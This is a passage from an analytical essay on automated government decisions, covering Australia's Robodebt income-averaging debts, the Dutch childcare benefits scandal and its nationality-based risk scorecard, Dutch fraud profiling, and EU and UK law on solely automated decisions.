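Suppose a single person without children earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the 2012–13 tax year, then lost their job and spent the other 13 on Newstart Allowance, the main unemployment benefit. They truthfully told Centrelink that they earned nothing while on the benefit. Their employer reported A$26,000 for the year without giving exact dates.

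Averaging turns this into A$1,000 in every fortnight. Under the 2012–13 rules, the first A$62 of fortnightly income did not affect the benefit. Each dollar from there to A$250 reduced it by 50 cents, and each dollar above A$250 reduced it by 60 cents. The averaged income therefore reduces the benefit by

0.5 × (250 − 62) + 0.6 × (1,000 − 250) = A$544.

The full benefit was A$492.60 a fortnight at the start of 2013, so the calculation implies that the person should have received nothing. Ignoring a small rise in the benefit that March, the false debt is

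13 × 492.60 = A$6,403.80.

The department often added a 10% penalty, which brings the calculated debt to about A$7,044. The person actually owes nothing. The tax office's figure and Centrelink's differ only because the person earned the money before claiming. If the employer had reported the exact dates, averaging would have left all the income in the first 13 fortnights and produced no debt, but employers did not have to report dates more precisely than the tax year.

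Averaging could also hide a real debt. Someone on the benefit all year who failed to declare A$1,500 from a single fortnight's work would owe that fortnight's whole benefit. Averaged over 26 fortnights, the A$1,500 is about A$58 a fortnight, which is under the A$62 threshold, so no debt appears. The acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigated complaints about the scheme, acknowledged that averaging had favoured some people and overstated the debts of others. Glenn (2017) nonetheless concluded in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available" to the department. In the example above, the department has only an annual total, so it cannot tell whether the person owes anything.

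### The checks that disappeared

Centrelink had compared its records with tax data for years. According to Glenn, the comparison produced about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and staff investigated the 20,000 or so that looked most serious. An officer would read the file, contact the person and, if necessary, require the employer to provide detailed pay records. Officers sometimes used averages, but only in limited circumstances and often with the person's agreement.

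The government removed these checks in two stages. From July 2015, staff applied the new approach by hand to 100,000 discrepancies. They no longer demanded records from employers, so people had to find their own payslips, sometimes from five years earlier. From September 2016, the computer sent the letters and calculated most debts without staff. Human Services expected to do about 783,000 reviews in 2016–17, 39 times the old number.

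The Royal Commission into the scheme, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, found that the department had deliberately left its compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. Only about 40% of people had made contact in the 2015 trials, according to the Commission's overview, reproduced in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). Officials could therefore have expected averaging to decide most cases. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

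The department restored some human help in 2017. It improved its letters, stopped automatically adding the penalty for people who responded, and hired many temporary staff to handle enquiries. But it still left people to find their own pay records. The government did not stop raising debts from averaged tax data alone until November 2019. An article in The Conversation's *Department of Human Services* collection reported that averaging would continue, with staff seeking additional "proof points".

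People were in the loop during the scheme's first year, but they applied the same unlawful method, much as Michigan's investigators confirmed fraud findings based on averaged wages. Having a human in the loop is therefore not enough, although the lawyer quoted by IDM summed up the Royal Commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". A caseworker could have prevented the debt in the example by asking the employer when the person had worked, the check the government had dropped.

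### What the government took

According to Murphy, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) gives a higher count, citing the Royal Commission, of 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people.

To collect the money, the government cut people's current benefits, seized their tax refunds, took money from their bank accounts and hired private debt collectors. Felicity de Somerville, a mother in Melbourne, lost A$11,500 from her bank account without warning in 2017, according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026). Some people first learned of their debt from a debt collector, because the department had written to an old address or to an online account they no longer checked. In 2016 Parliament abolished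 a six-year time limit on court action to recover old benefit debts. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended restoring it.

The state's coercive power made the error much worse. A bank that miscalculated a former customer's balance would have to persuade the customer or a court that the debt was real before it could collect. Centrelink could take the money first and leave the person to prove the mistake. Some people told the court that the demands had made them consider suicide, and a mother wrote that her son had killed himself after receiving one.

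The government expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. Instead, after refunds and other costs, the scheme lost A$565 million, according to a Royal Commission figure cited in the Australian Greens' *Robodebt*.

### Five years of warnings

Lawyers and tribunal members repeatedly questioned averaging while the government was planning or running the scheme. The table draws on the Royal Commission's overview and Murphy's judgment.

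| When | Who questioned averaging | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers inside Social Services | Left averaging out of the proposal to Cabinet |
| Up to May 2017 | The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, in about 29 decisions | Corrected those cases and kept averaging |
| Early 2017 | The Ombudsman | Gave him a new legal opinion that supported averaging |
| August 2018 | The law firm Clayton Utz, in draft advice | Never had the advice finalised |
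| March 2019 | Government solicitors working on a court case | Recalculated that person's debt as zero and sought more advice |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer | Stopped relying on averaging alone two months later |

The first warning reached a minister in February 2015, when officials gave the social services minister, Scott Morrison, a briefing that included his own department's advice that the scheme would need a change in the law. Morrison agreed that they should develop the plan and work on the necessary changes. By 3 March, officials had written in their draft for Cabinet that no new law was needed and that the method of calculating overpayments would stay the same. Changing the law would have meant asking Parliament to rewrite people's benefit entitlements for past years, which the Royal Commission thought would certainly have met opposition.

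The tribunal could overturn individual debts, but in practice it could not stop the scheme. When it rejected averaging in one case, Human Services obtained better evidence about that person and kept using averaging for everyone else. The department did not appeal, although an appeal could have settled the legal question. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, so other people challenging debts were unlikely to know about them. The court in the Dutch student grant case, by contrast, had corrected the rule itself.

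Officials misled the Ombudsman. Social Services gave him its new legal opinion but initially withheld the 2014 advice. When he pressed for it, senior officials falsely told him that Human Services had since changed the scheme to meet the lawyers' concerns. The Ombudsman left the legal question out of his April 2017 report, and ministers cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful. In April 2019, seven months before the government gave up averaging, the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) was "pleased" with the departments' progress on his office's earlier recommendations.

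Critics said the system had an error rate of about 20%, because the department found no debt in that share of the cases where someone contacted it. Glenn's report also rejected this label, because the old manual process had produced a similar figure. But the comparison doesn't cover people who never replied. Under the old process staff could ask the employer, whereas the new system averaged these people's income and sent them a debt that nobody had checked.

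### What finally stopped it

By January 2017, after the department had begun sending 20,000 notices a week, newspapers and social media were full of stories of false debts. The Royal Commission thought the government should have abandoned or drastically changed the scheme at that point, but ministers defended it. Alan Tudge, the human services minister, used information about welfare recipients in the media to discourage criticism, which the Royal Commission called an abuse of power.

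Two women, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, then took the government to the Federal Court in separate cases. In Masterton's case, which came first, the department's lawyers advised in March 2019 that averaging could not prove a debt. The department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case without risking a ruling against averaging. On 19 November 2019, the government announced that it would stop raising debts from averaged tax data alone. On 27 November, it agreed to a declaration in Amato's case that her debt was invalid.

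The scheme had by then run for over four years. The government ended it about five years after its own lawyers' first warning and nearly three years after the public outcry, but only two months after the Solicitor-General's advice. The court cases seem to have been decisive, because a judge could issue a ruling on averaging that the department could not quietly confine to one person. The Conversation also credits activists, journalists, politicians and legal aid. Their pressure probably helped people bring the cases, but two years of it had not changed the policy.

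Elections did not stop Robodebt either. Voters re-elected the government in May 2019 while the scheme was still running, though an election is a poor measure of what voters think of one policy. The Royal Commission began in August 2022, after a new government had taken office.

### Who held authority?

On one reading, ministers and officials were in charge throughout and chose to use the automated system. The researcher Paul Henman, cited by Carney, argues that Robodebt was not a "techno-failure" and criticises a public service that was too eager to please its ministers. Nataliya Ilyushina, quoted in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, likewise blames people's poor judgement about what the system could do.

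The alternative reading is that the people supposedly in control of the system could not see, or did not want to see, that it was treating people wrongly. In 2021, Justice Murphy leaned towards incompetence as the explanation, writing that one should usually choose a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy. Murphy thought that ministers and senior officials should have known averaging was unreliable, but found little evidence that they actually knew the scheme was unlawful.

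The Royal Commission then obtained thousands of documents, many of which the victims' lawyers had never seen. It found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled by not asking why the legal problem was no longer in the proposal. Its preface, quoted in APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission*, described "dishonesty and collusion" to conceal that the scheme had no legal basis. Another Federal Court judge, Beach (2026), dismissed the idea of an innocent mistake in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, calling the scheme an "abrogation of ministerial responsibility". Beach thought the case against the officials was especially strong from 2017.

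The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate the six people whom the Royal Commission referred to it, reasoning that the Royal Commission had already fully explored their conduct, as Curtis reported in *National Anti-Corruption Commission drops investigation into six robodebt bureaucrats*. It later investigated them, and in March 2026 it found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, according to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*. Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015. Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

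The commission cleared the other four, including Morrison. According to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*, it blamed shortcomings in the departments for his failure to notice the misleading advice. Corruption is a narrower charge than neglecting a minister's duties, so clearing him of it does not contradict everything the Royal Commission found. But the two inquiries seem to disagree about how much he was at fault for missing the problem.

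The evidence favours the first reading. Some people could not see what was wrong. Most of the Cabinet, for example, had a proposal that did not mention averaging. But officials wrote that proposal, and the computer played no part in it. The people running the scheme had legal warnings in writing from the start, and from 2017 they also had tribunal decisions and public complaints. In Aghion and Tirole's model, superiors approve bad recommendations because finding out the facts takes effort. Here other people had already found the facts, and senior officials ignored or hid them.

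Automation still mattered, because at the old rate of 20,000 reviews a year, the 866,857 cases in the original plan would have taken about 43 years. The government could have promised such large savings only with a cheap process, and this one was cheap because it removed the staff who might have noticed that a debt was false. Ministers kept final authority over the scheme and ended it with an announcement once they decided to. But a formula effectively determined most individual debts, although Australian law attributes such decisions to officials.

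### Refunds, compensation and reform

In May 2020 the government promised to refund everything people had paid towards debts based wholly or partly on averaging, and to cancel what they still owed. It paid another A$112 million under the settlement that Murphy approved in 2021. After the Royal Commission uncovered new documents, two victims tried to reopen the settlement so they could claim officials had knowingly or recklessly broken the law.

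The government settled again, and in June 2026 Beach approved a further A$475 million in compensation, plus up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs. When announcing the agreement, the government called it the largest class action settlement in Australian history (Rowland, *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*). About 125,000 people will share the money, AAP reported in September in *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

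People who repaid an unlawful debt can take a fixed A$1,750 or apply for an individual assessment, which may bring them more. Those who paid nothing can claim A$1,000 if they show that the demand harmed them. The settlement also covers close relatives and partners who developed a psychiatric illness after a death that a Robodebt contributed to. In *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026, Services Australia expects people to receive the fixed payments by March 2027 and the first individually assessed payments in mid-2028, more than a decade after the government first wrote to some of them.

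No official has faced criminal charges over the scheme. The anti-corruption commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because it lacked enough admissible evidence to prove a crime. Key admissions they made during its investigation could not be used against them in a criminal trial. The officials responsible have mostly faced criticism, and the public has paid for the refunds, compensation and lawyers.

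The Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions. Under it, people would have a clear way to seek review, departments would explain in plain language when and how they used automation, and independent experts could examine the rules behind it. A public body would audit the systems for fairness and technical faults. Outside experts who saw Robodebt's rules would quickly have spotted the income averaging, and an auditor could have investigated without waiting for a victim to complain.

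The government accepted all the recommendations fully or in principle, but on automation it promised only to consider a legal framework and an auditor, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. It moved faster on other matters, and by March 2026 it had carried out recommendations on how departments prepare budget proposals and respond to the Ombudsman, the two processes that Withnell and Wilson had corrupted. That month, in *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), the independent MP Kate Chaney was still calling for stronger regulation of automated decisions.

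Carney is a welfare law scholar and former tribunal member whose criticism of averaging helped prompt the 2018 legal advice. He tested the reforms against an imagined future scheme with similar flaws, and concluded that individuals again have adequate ways to correct a wrong decision, but that the reforms do much less to prevent a faulty system from harming thousands of people at once. Under Robodebt, the tribunal had corrected individual debts, but the department kept sending the same demand to everyone else.

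## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

For years, the Dutch tax authority demanded that tens of thousands of parents repay childcare benefits, often in full and over small mistakes, and treated many of them as fraudsters. The scandal is often cited as a warning about government algorithms. Officials used a risk model to help choose which parents to check, and it treated not having Dutch citizenship as a risk factor. But the model did not set the size of anyone's debt, and officials started some of the harshest investigations without it.

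The benefit covers part of the cost of registered childcare, from a third for high-income families to as much as 96% for low-income families. About 583,000 households received it in 2020, according to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) on how officials used applicants' nationality. Toeslagen, the tax authority's benefits division, pays the benefit in advance and settles the final amount later. Paying in advance gets families the money when they need it, but it also lets fraudsters collect it and disappear. In one notorious case, a criminal gang brought people from Bulgaria to register at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and sent them home with some cash. Toeslagen had been focusing more on fraud since 2011, partly because of political choices, and this case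 made it do so even more.

### The risk classification model

Toeslagen's computer system calculated each award and, once a month, turned the draft awards into formal decisions. Officials held back a small number for checking. From 2013 they used a "risk classification model" to find applications that were likely to contain errors. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reconstructed how it worked:

1. Toeslagen trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications.
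2. The training produced a scorecard, which gave points for a few dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and the childcare.
3. Each month, the model scored new applications and changes to existing ones from 0 to 1. The more an application resembled the incorrect examples, the higher its score.
4. Officials received the 100 applications with the highest scores.

Toeslagen also described the last step slightly differently, saying that officials in principle checked everything that scored above 0.8 and then whatever scored next highest.

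One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The scorecard from May 2018 seems to have given non-citizens 8 points and citizens −1. Nobody could reach a high score on this indicator alone, but the nine-point difference could decide which of two similar applications made the top 100. Toeslagen had a good reason to ask about residence, since foreigners qualify for the benefit only if they live in the country lawfully, but the model had no indicator for lawful residence. The data protection authority concluded that a less intrusive method would have been enough, and that using citizenship was unlawful and discriminatory.

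Toeslagen said it had used the indicator since 2013, and the authority found records of it from March 2016. Toeslagen dropped it in October 2018 because retraining had shown that it no longer helped to predict errors, not because of concerns about discrimination.

A model trained on earlier cases can also reproduce officials' earlier suspicions. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants, and 10% of each group make errors. If officials check 400 people from the first group and 100 from the second, they will find about 40 errors in the first and 10 in the second. A developer who counts every unchecked application as correct will conclude that the first group is four times as risky, while one who uses only the checked applications will find the same 10% error rate in both. Whether Toeslagen's model had this fault depends on how staff chose its training examples.

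### What the reviewer was told

The officials who checked an application did not know why the model had flagged it. They could study the application, phone the parents or ask for documents, so they had better evidence than the Los Angeles caseworkers who had to judge a chatbot from memory. But they could not tell whether a high score came from an odd childcare arrangement or partly from the lack of Dutch nationality. An official who knows only that a file was flagged may also keep looking until they find a fault.

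Parents knew even less. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), those who asked what was wrong with their application often got no answer. Even an official who wanted to help could not have explained why the application was flagged.

Amnesty calls the model a "black box" and stresses that it could change without anyone reprogramming it. The model was a black box to the officials reviewing cases, but that was Toeslagen's choice. The model was a scorecard, a list of points much like the one behind the Public Safety Assessment in American courts, so Toeslagen could have shown officials which indicators had raised each score. It gave the data protection authority eight scorecards from between March 2016 and April 2019. Toeslagen's staff could have read each new version and asked why citizenship was on it.

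A flag could delay a family's payment while an official asked for evidence. If the official approved the application, Toeslagen paid the family, including any arrears. The delay could hurt a family with daycare bills to pay, but families suffered most when an official found a fault.

### From a flag to full repayment

A hypothetical case shows the effect of the rules. A low-income couple's childcare costs €15,000 a year. The benefit covers 96% of this, or €14,400, and the couple must pay the other €600 but can afford only €400. The next year they change their childcare hours, and the model ranks the change among the month's 100 riskiest. An official stops the benefit, asks for the contract and proof of payment, and notices the missing €200.

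The family has received a 96% subsidy on €200 that they never spent. A proportionate claim would be

0.96 × 200 = €192.

Toeslagen instead reclaimed the whole €14,400, 75 times as much. A high-income family with the same missing €200 would have received a subsidy of only a third of its childcare costs and owed about €5,000. The poorest parents therefore faced the largest debts for the same mistake. Amnesty International reports that Toeslagen could also reclaim the whole subsidy over a missing signature on the childcare contract.

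If the official also labelled the parents as fraudsters, a second rule applied. When such parents owed more than €3,000, Toeslagen assumed without checking that they had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and they lost the right to repay in instalments. The invented family would therefore have to pay its €14,400 bill at once. Toeslagen used the threshold to process thousands of requests for payment plans more quickly, which required no prediction or machine learning.

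### Investigations of whole groups

Many families also came under suspicion through a team that the tax authority set up in 2013 to find people who organised fraud, such as the owners of childminding agencies. The team acted on tips from the police, health inspectors and other officials. They might report that a childminder's hours did not add up, or that someone had logged in to many parents' accounts from one internet address. Toeslagen then collected data on all the parents involved, including their nationality and any second nationality. Officials thought a shared nationality could be a sign of organised fraud.

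Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found two cases from 2014 in which this went much further:

- Tax officials suspected that someone was misusing the identities of 120 to 150 people, linked to a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam, to claim false tax deductions for gifts. Toeslagen pulled the records of everyone with Ghanaian nationality who had applied for a benefit since the start of 2013, including 6,047 people who had applied for childcare benefit.
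- Two people's identity numbers from an old fraud case became active again. Toeslagen pulled the records of 363 Bulgarian childcare applicants, judged 246 of them risky and decided to send them a letter.

Amnesty writes that Toeslagen investigated all 6,047 Ghanaians. The data protection authority's more cautious account is that officials analysed the records and found no clear link between nationality and abuse. Toeslagen said it then went no further, but the authority could not confirm this.

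The risk model did not choose these cases. Staff sometimes looked up the scores of the parents involved to see whether many of them were high, so the model could strengthen a suspicion that someone already had. Toeslagen had no fixed policy for what happened next, so it depended mainly on officials' experience. This human discretion left plenty of room for prejudice. Nextens reported that at a daycare centre in Almere, half of the parents lost their benefit, and nearly all of them were of foreign origin.

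Toeslagen also gave its overseers false information, as Australian officials did over Robodebt. In July 2017 the tax authority told the data protection authority that it held no data on Dutch applicants' second nationality and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. In April 2019 the director of Toeslagen admitted that this was wrong or incomplete. In January 2020 Toeslagen's system still listed a second nationality for 110,000 Dutch citizens.

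### All or nothing

Parents have to repay any benefit they were not entitled to. Toeslagen took this to mean that parents who could not show they had paid their full share of the childcare costs were entitled to nothing. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld this reading for years. A parent who could not show payment of €200 could take the case to the highest court and still owe the entire benefit, whereas Robodebt's victims could at least get their own debts corrected by a tribunal. The court changed its position in October 2019 and allowed Toeslagen to reclaim only part of the benefit.

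Toeslagen also had a financial reason to be strict. According to Amnesty International, it had to show that its fraud detection was efficient by recovering enough money to cover the costs. In 2016 and 2017, four official advisory bodies warned that the design of the benefits system could quickly get people into serious financial trouble. The National Ombudsman concluded in 2017 that Toeslagen had been disproportionately harsh to 232 families. Ministers and parliament could have changed the law at any point, and the court could have interpreted it differently.

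### How much the algorithm mattered

A rough calculation suggests that the model accounts for a small share of the victims. At 100 applications a month, it would have sent officials about 7,200 between 2013 and 2018. Even if each had led to injustice for a different family, those families would equal only about a tenth of the roughly 69,500 parents who had applied for compensation by the deadline at the end of 2023. The true share could be higher, because some of those parents were not victims and officials may have checked more than 100 applications in some months.

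The official inquiries and Amnesty differ mostly in what they set out to examine. The data protection authority looked only at nationality. It found discrimination in both the model and the group investigations, but did not try to determine how much of the total harm came from each. Amnesty wrote about the model because it considered the model "a small but important and underreported aspect" of the scandal. It described the use of citizenship as racial profiling. The government replied that looking at citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. Amnesty was right to reject this, since a scorecard that adds points for not being Dutch distinguishes by nationality.

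Two parliamentary inquiries blamed people and institutions above all. The first, *Ongekend onrecht* (Unprecedented Injustice), concluded in December 2020 that the treatment of parents had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised ministers, parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority. The second, *Blind voor mens en recht* (Blind to People and the Law), examined fraud policy more widely. It reached a similar verdict in February 2024 and warned that a new scandal could still happen.

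Later accounts sometimes give the model a larger role than the evidence supports. In UvA's *Risk profiling by the government* (2026), the computer scientist Sennay Ghebreab says officials used dual nationality, among other things, to decide who was high-risk. That fits the group investigations, but the data protection authority found that the model treated a Dutch citizen with a second nationality as simply Dutch.

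The model had some effective authority over which files officials opened, but the all-or-nothing rule did far more damage once they had opened them. Without the model, officials would still have investigated whole groups of parents and claimed back every euro, though fewer foreigners might have had their applications checked. The invented family would have owed €192 if the rule had not existed, whether an official or the model had selected them.

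### Resignation and compensation

The whole cabinet resigned in January 2021, a month after the first inquiry reported. In the election two months later, Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party was again the largest, and Rutte led the next government. Prosecutors decided against a criminal investigation of the tax authority. The data protection authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million for the misuse of nationality data, as Computable reported, but this meant one part of the state was paying another.

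The government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it recognised as a victim. After a full assessment, about 60% of them have received only that minimum, and the rest have received more. In answers to the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026), the government said it expected the whole operation to cost no more than €11.6 billion and aimed to finish it by the end of 2027.

It had completed the last full assessments by February 2026, but some parents were still waiting for compensation for further losses, according to Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reported that a foundation handling many of these claims was settling about 300 a month in September and needed to reach at least 675 to meet the 2027 target.

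The government has also paid people it should not have paid. Seven people closely involved in the assessments told the newspaper NRC that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). Senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, which delayed help for the real victims. The ministry did not explicitly deny this, but said it could not know the number without reassessing every file. It does not plan to ask for the money back, a humane decision and the opposite of how Toeslagen once treated a missing €200. Yet a fixed payment to a whole category of people, like the old repayment rule, saved officials the work of finding out what had happened to each family.

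Money cannot repair all of the harm. Amnesty International describes evictions, illness and divorce. Some affected families also had children taken into care. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reports on Gerda and Jürgen Deceuninck, whose daughters, aged 12 and 13, had recently come home from a foster family. Parents were angry because the government had not kept its promise to review the files of all such children.

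The scandal may still cost the state more money. A court in The Hague held the state liable for harm suffered by one affected parent's children. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) asked the government about this new ruling in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, parliamentary questions from 3 December.

### Rotterdam and the student finance agency

Other Dutch authorities used models to look for fraud. From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used machine learning to rank people on welfare for investigation. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports and WIRED later obtained the model and found that it used 315 pieces of information about each person, including age, gender and knowledge of Dutch. A person's language skills can reveal a migrant background even if the model isn't given their nationality. Some of the information came from caseworkers' impressions, for example of a person's appearance,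 so a caseworker's prejudice could affect the ranking. The city stopped using the model after its audit office warned about bias.

The student finance agency, DUO, pays a larger grant to students who live away from their parents. It gave each recipient a risk score, based on their type of education, their age and how far they lived from their parents, to find students who were only pretending to have moved out. The score did not use origin as a factor, but research in 2023 showed that DUO's fraud investigations had mainly targeted students from migrant backgrounds, as Delta's *Commission* reports. DUO stopped using the profile that year and apologised in 2024 for indirect discrimination. The government set aside about €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students.

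The problem at DUO is harder to guard against than the one at Toeslagen. Anyone who read Toeslagen's scorecard could see that it included nationality. To discover the problem at DUO, someone had to compare how often the agency checked students from different backgrounds, which requires data on those backgrounds.

### The call for a halt

The scandal also helped bring about a State Commission against Discrimination and Racism (Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme). Its *Principes voor profilering* (2026), published on 7 May, urged the government to end its current data-driven profiling and limit its spread. The commission argued that profiling is a political choice about how a government treats its citizens, though agencies present it as a technical one. People often do not know that an agency has profiled them, or on what grounds. If the government continues, the commission wants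 it to prove first that a profile does not discriminate. NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026) described the proposal as a temporary halt until safeguards exist.

The commission would replace profiling with random checks or, where possible, checks on everyone. Ghebreab, who co-chaired the subcommittee behind the report, says research has found random checks to be at least as effective as profiling. This can be true only of profiles that are barely better than chance. If 5% of all applications contain an error but 20% of those flagged by a model do, a thousand random checks would find about 50 errors, while a thousand checks of flagged applications would find about 200.

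The commission's stronger argument is that agencies often have no evidence that their profiles work. Random checks are the best way to get that evidence, because they show how common errors are among people the model would not have flagged. They also spread the burden of checks evenly, which matters when several agencies' profiles keep selecting the same people. An agency could keep a good model and also check a random sample.

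The government has not adopted the proposal. In May the home affairs minister also refused to make public bodies use a discrimination test that the commission had developed, despite a motion in parliament, according to DutchNews (2026). In the test, staff examine their own procedures over four group sessions. In June the MP Sandra Beckerman proposed, in *Motie van het lid Beckerman* (2026), that parliament ask the government to carry out the recommendations on profiling. In July the government said it would need some time to respond to all of the commission's advice.

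### Did the fall of a government change practice?

The worst practices at Toeslagen ended before the cabinet resigned, so the resignation cannot have ended them.

| When | What changed |
|---|---|
| October 2018 | Toeslagen removed citizenship from its risk model |
| June 2019 | Toeslagen stopped requesting nationality in its group investigations |
| October 2019 | The Council of State allowed partial repayment |
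| December 2020 | The government promised victims at least €30,000 |
| January 2021 | The cabinet resigned |
| 2021 | Rotterdam stopped using its welfare model |
| 2023 | DUO stopped using its student profile |

Journalists, MPs and parents had been pressing the government long before 2021, and their pressure probably had more effect than the resignation. The scandal may also have made individual officials more careful, as researchers suggested after Dutch civil servants showed no bias in the experiment on teacher evaluations.

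Profiling has not declined in the same way. DUO kept its profile for more than two years after the cabinet fell, and the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme finds that government bodies increasingly use data-driven profiling. Even a defeat in court may change little. In 2023 an appeal court ruled that the border police may not use skin colour as a reason to check someone's identity. According to NL Times, the government decided that the ruling applied only to that case and did not affect its data-driven profiling.

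Outsiders cannot easily tell how many such profiles remain in use. The government's public register of algorithms is incomplete because agencies choose what to enter and how to classify it.

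## What the law counts as a human decision

The Dutch student finance agency kept scoring students for five years after European law gave people a right not to be subject to decisions made solely by a computer. Officials investigated the flagged students before taking back any money, so the final decision did not look automated. Most laws in this area raise the same problem, because they reserve some role for a person and someone then has to decide how much that person must do.

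### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises them and provides safeguards. Any agency could avoid the rule if one human signature were enough to stop a decision being "solely" automated.

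The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), closed part of this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender turned down a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told OQ her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said its customers, such as banks, made the actual decisions.

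The CJEU disagreed. It held that "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score, which a computer had done. The score also affected people significantly, because the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. So the score was itself the decision, even though the bank sent the refusal.

The judges also worried about who would explain the refusal. If the law had counted only the bank's refusal as a decision, OQ could not have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank generally would not have known how the score worked. Dutch parents were in a similar position when the officials checking their applications did not know why the model had flagged them.

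In effect, the CJEU placed the legal duties on whoever had real authority over the decision. By that reasoning, a ministry's software may already have decided a benefit claim by the time the draft refusal reaches the caseworker. But SCHUFA and the banks were separate organisations, so it is less clear how far the ruling applies within a single agency.

Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the result depended on a finding of fact about how banks behave. Such a finding can mislead about how much a score changes decisions. Suppose a bank refuses 98 of 100 applicants with low scores. If its staff would have refused 95 of them without seeing the score, the score changed three outcomes. If they would have refused 40, it changed 58. The bank refuses applicants in "almost all cases" either way, so telling the two situations apart would take a trial like Dane County's, which few agencies run.

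Governments can also propose a law that authorises their own automated decisions, an exception that private companies do not control. The CJEU limited this power by requiring such a law to guard against errors and discrimination, and to let people obtain human intervention, give their views and challenge the decision. Article 22 spells out a right to human intervention only for decisions based on a contract or consent, but the judges relied on the regulation's preamble to extend it to decisions authorised by law.

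They also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. This matters for people who never learn that a computer has scored them and so cannot complain.

### Britain moves the person to the end

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose rules on automated decisions came fully into force on 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London councils, says that human review must be timely, meaningful and competent.

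This definition makes it harder to pass off a rubber stamp as a human decision. But the Act also made automated decisions easier to justify. It keeps a general restriction on them mainly where they use especially sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnicity or religion. For most other significant decisions, an agency can leave everything to the computer if it provides the safeguards in Article 22C:

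- It tells the person about the decision.
- It lets them make their case.
- It lets them obtain human intervention.
- It lets them contest the decision.

The legal charity Public Law Project objected to this change while Parliament was considering the bill. It argued in its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* that, except for decisions using sensitive data, the bill removed people's right not to have computers make significant decisions about them without meaningful human involvement.

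A computer can therefore refuse a benefit claim immediately, and a person might review the refusal only if the claimant asks. This safeguard is weak if few people ask, as happened with fraud findings in Michigan.

Ministers can also change what counts as a human decision. Article 22D lets the Secretary of State declare by regulation that a particular kind of case does or does not have meaningful human involvement, if both Houses of Parliament approve. A government could use this power to declare that a hasty signature is or is not enough.

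The safeguards are weaker where the state uses force or works in secret. Police may withhold them when necessary to protect, for example, an investigation or national security, but a person must then meaningfully reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. For the intelligence services, a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to "accept, reject or influence" it. A decision would therefore not count as entirely automated if an intelligence officer could have rejected the recommendation but never read it.

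### A duty to find out

An older British rule requires more of officials, whether or not they use a computer. It comes from *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside MBC*, a 1976 House of Lords case about schools. Voters in Tameside, near Manchester, had elected a Conservative council that wanted to keep five grammar schools, which select pupils by ability. The education secretary ordered the council to carry out its Labour predecessor's plan to end selection. The law allowed this order only if he was satisfied that the council was acting unreasonably.

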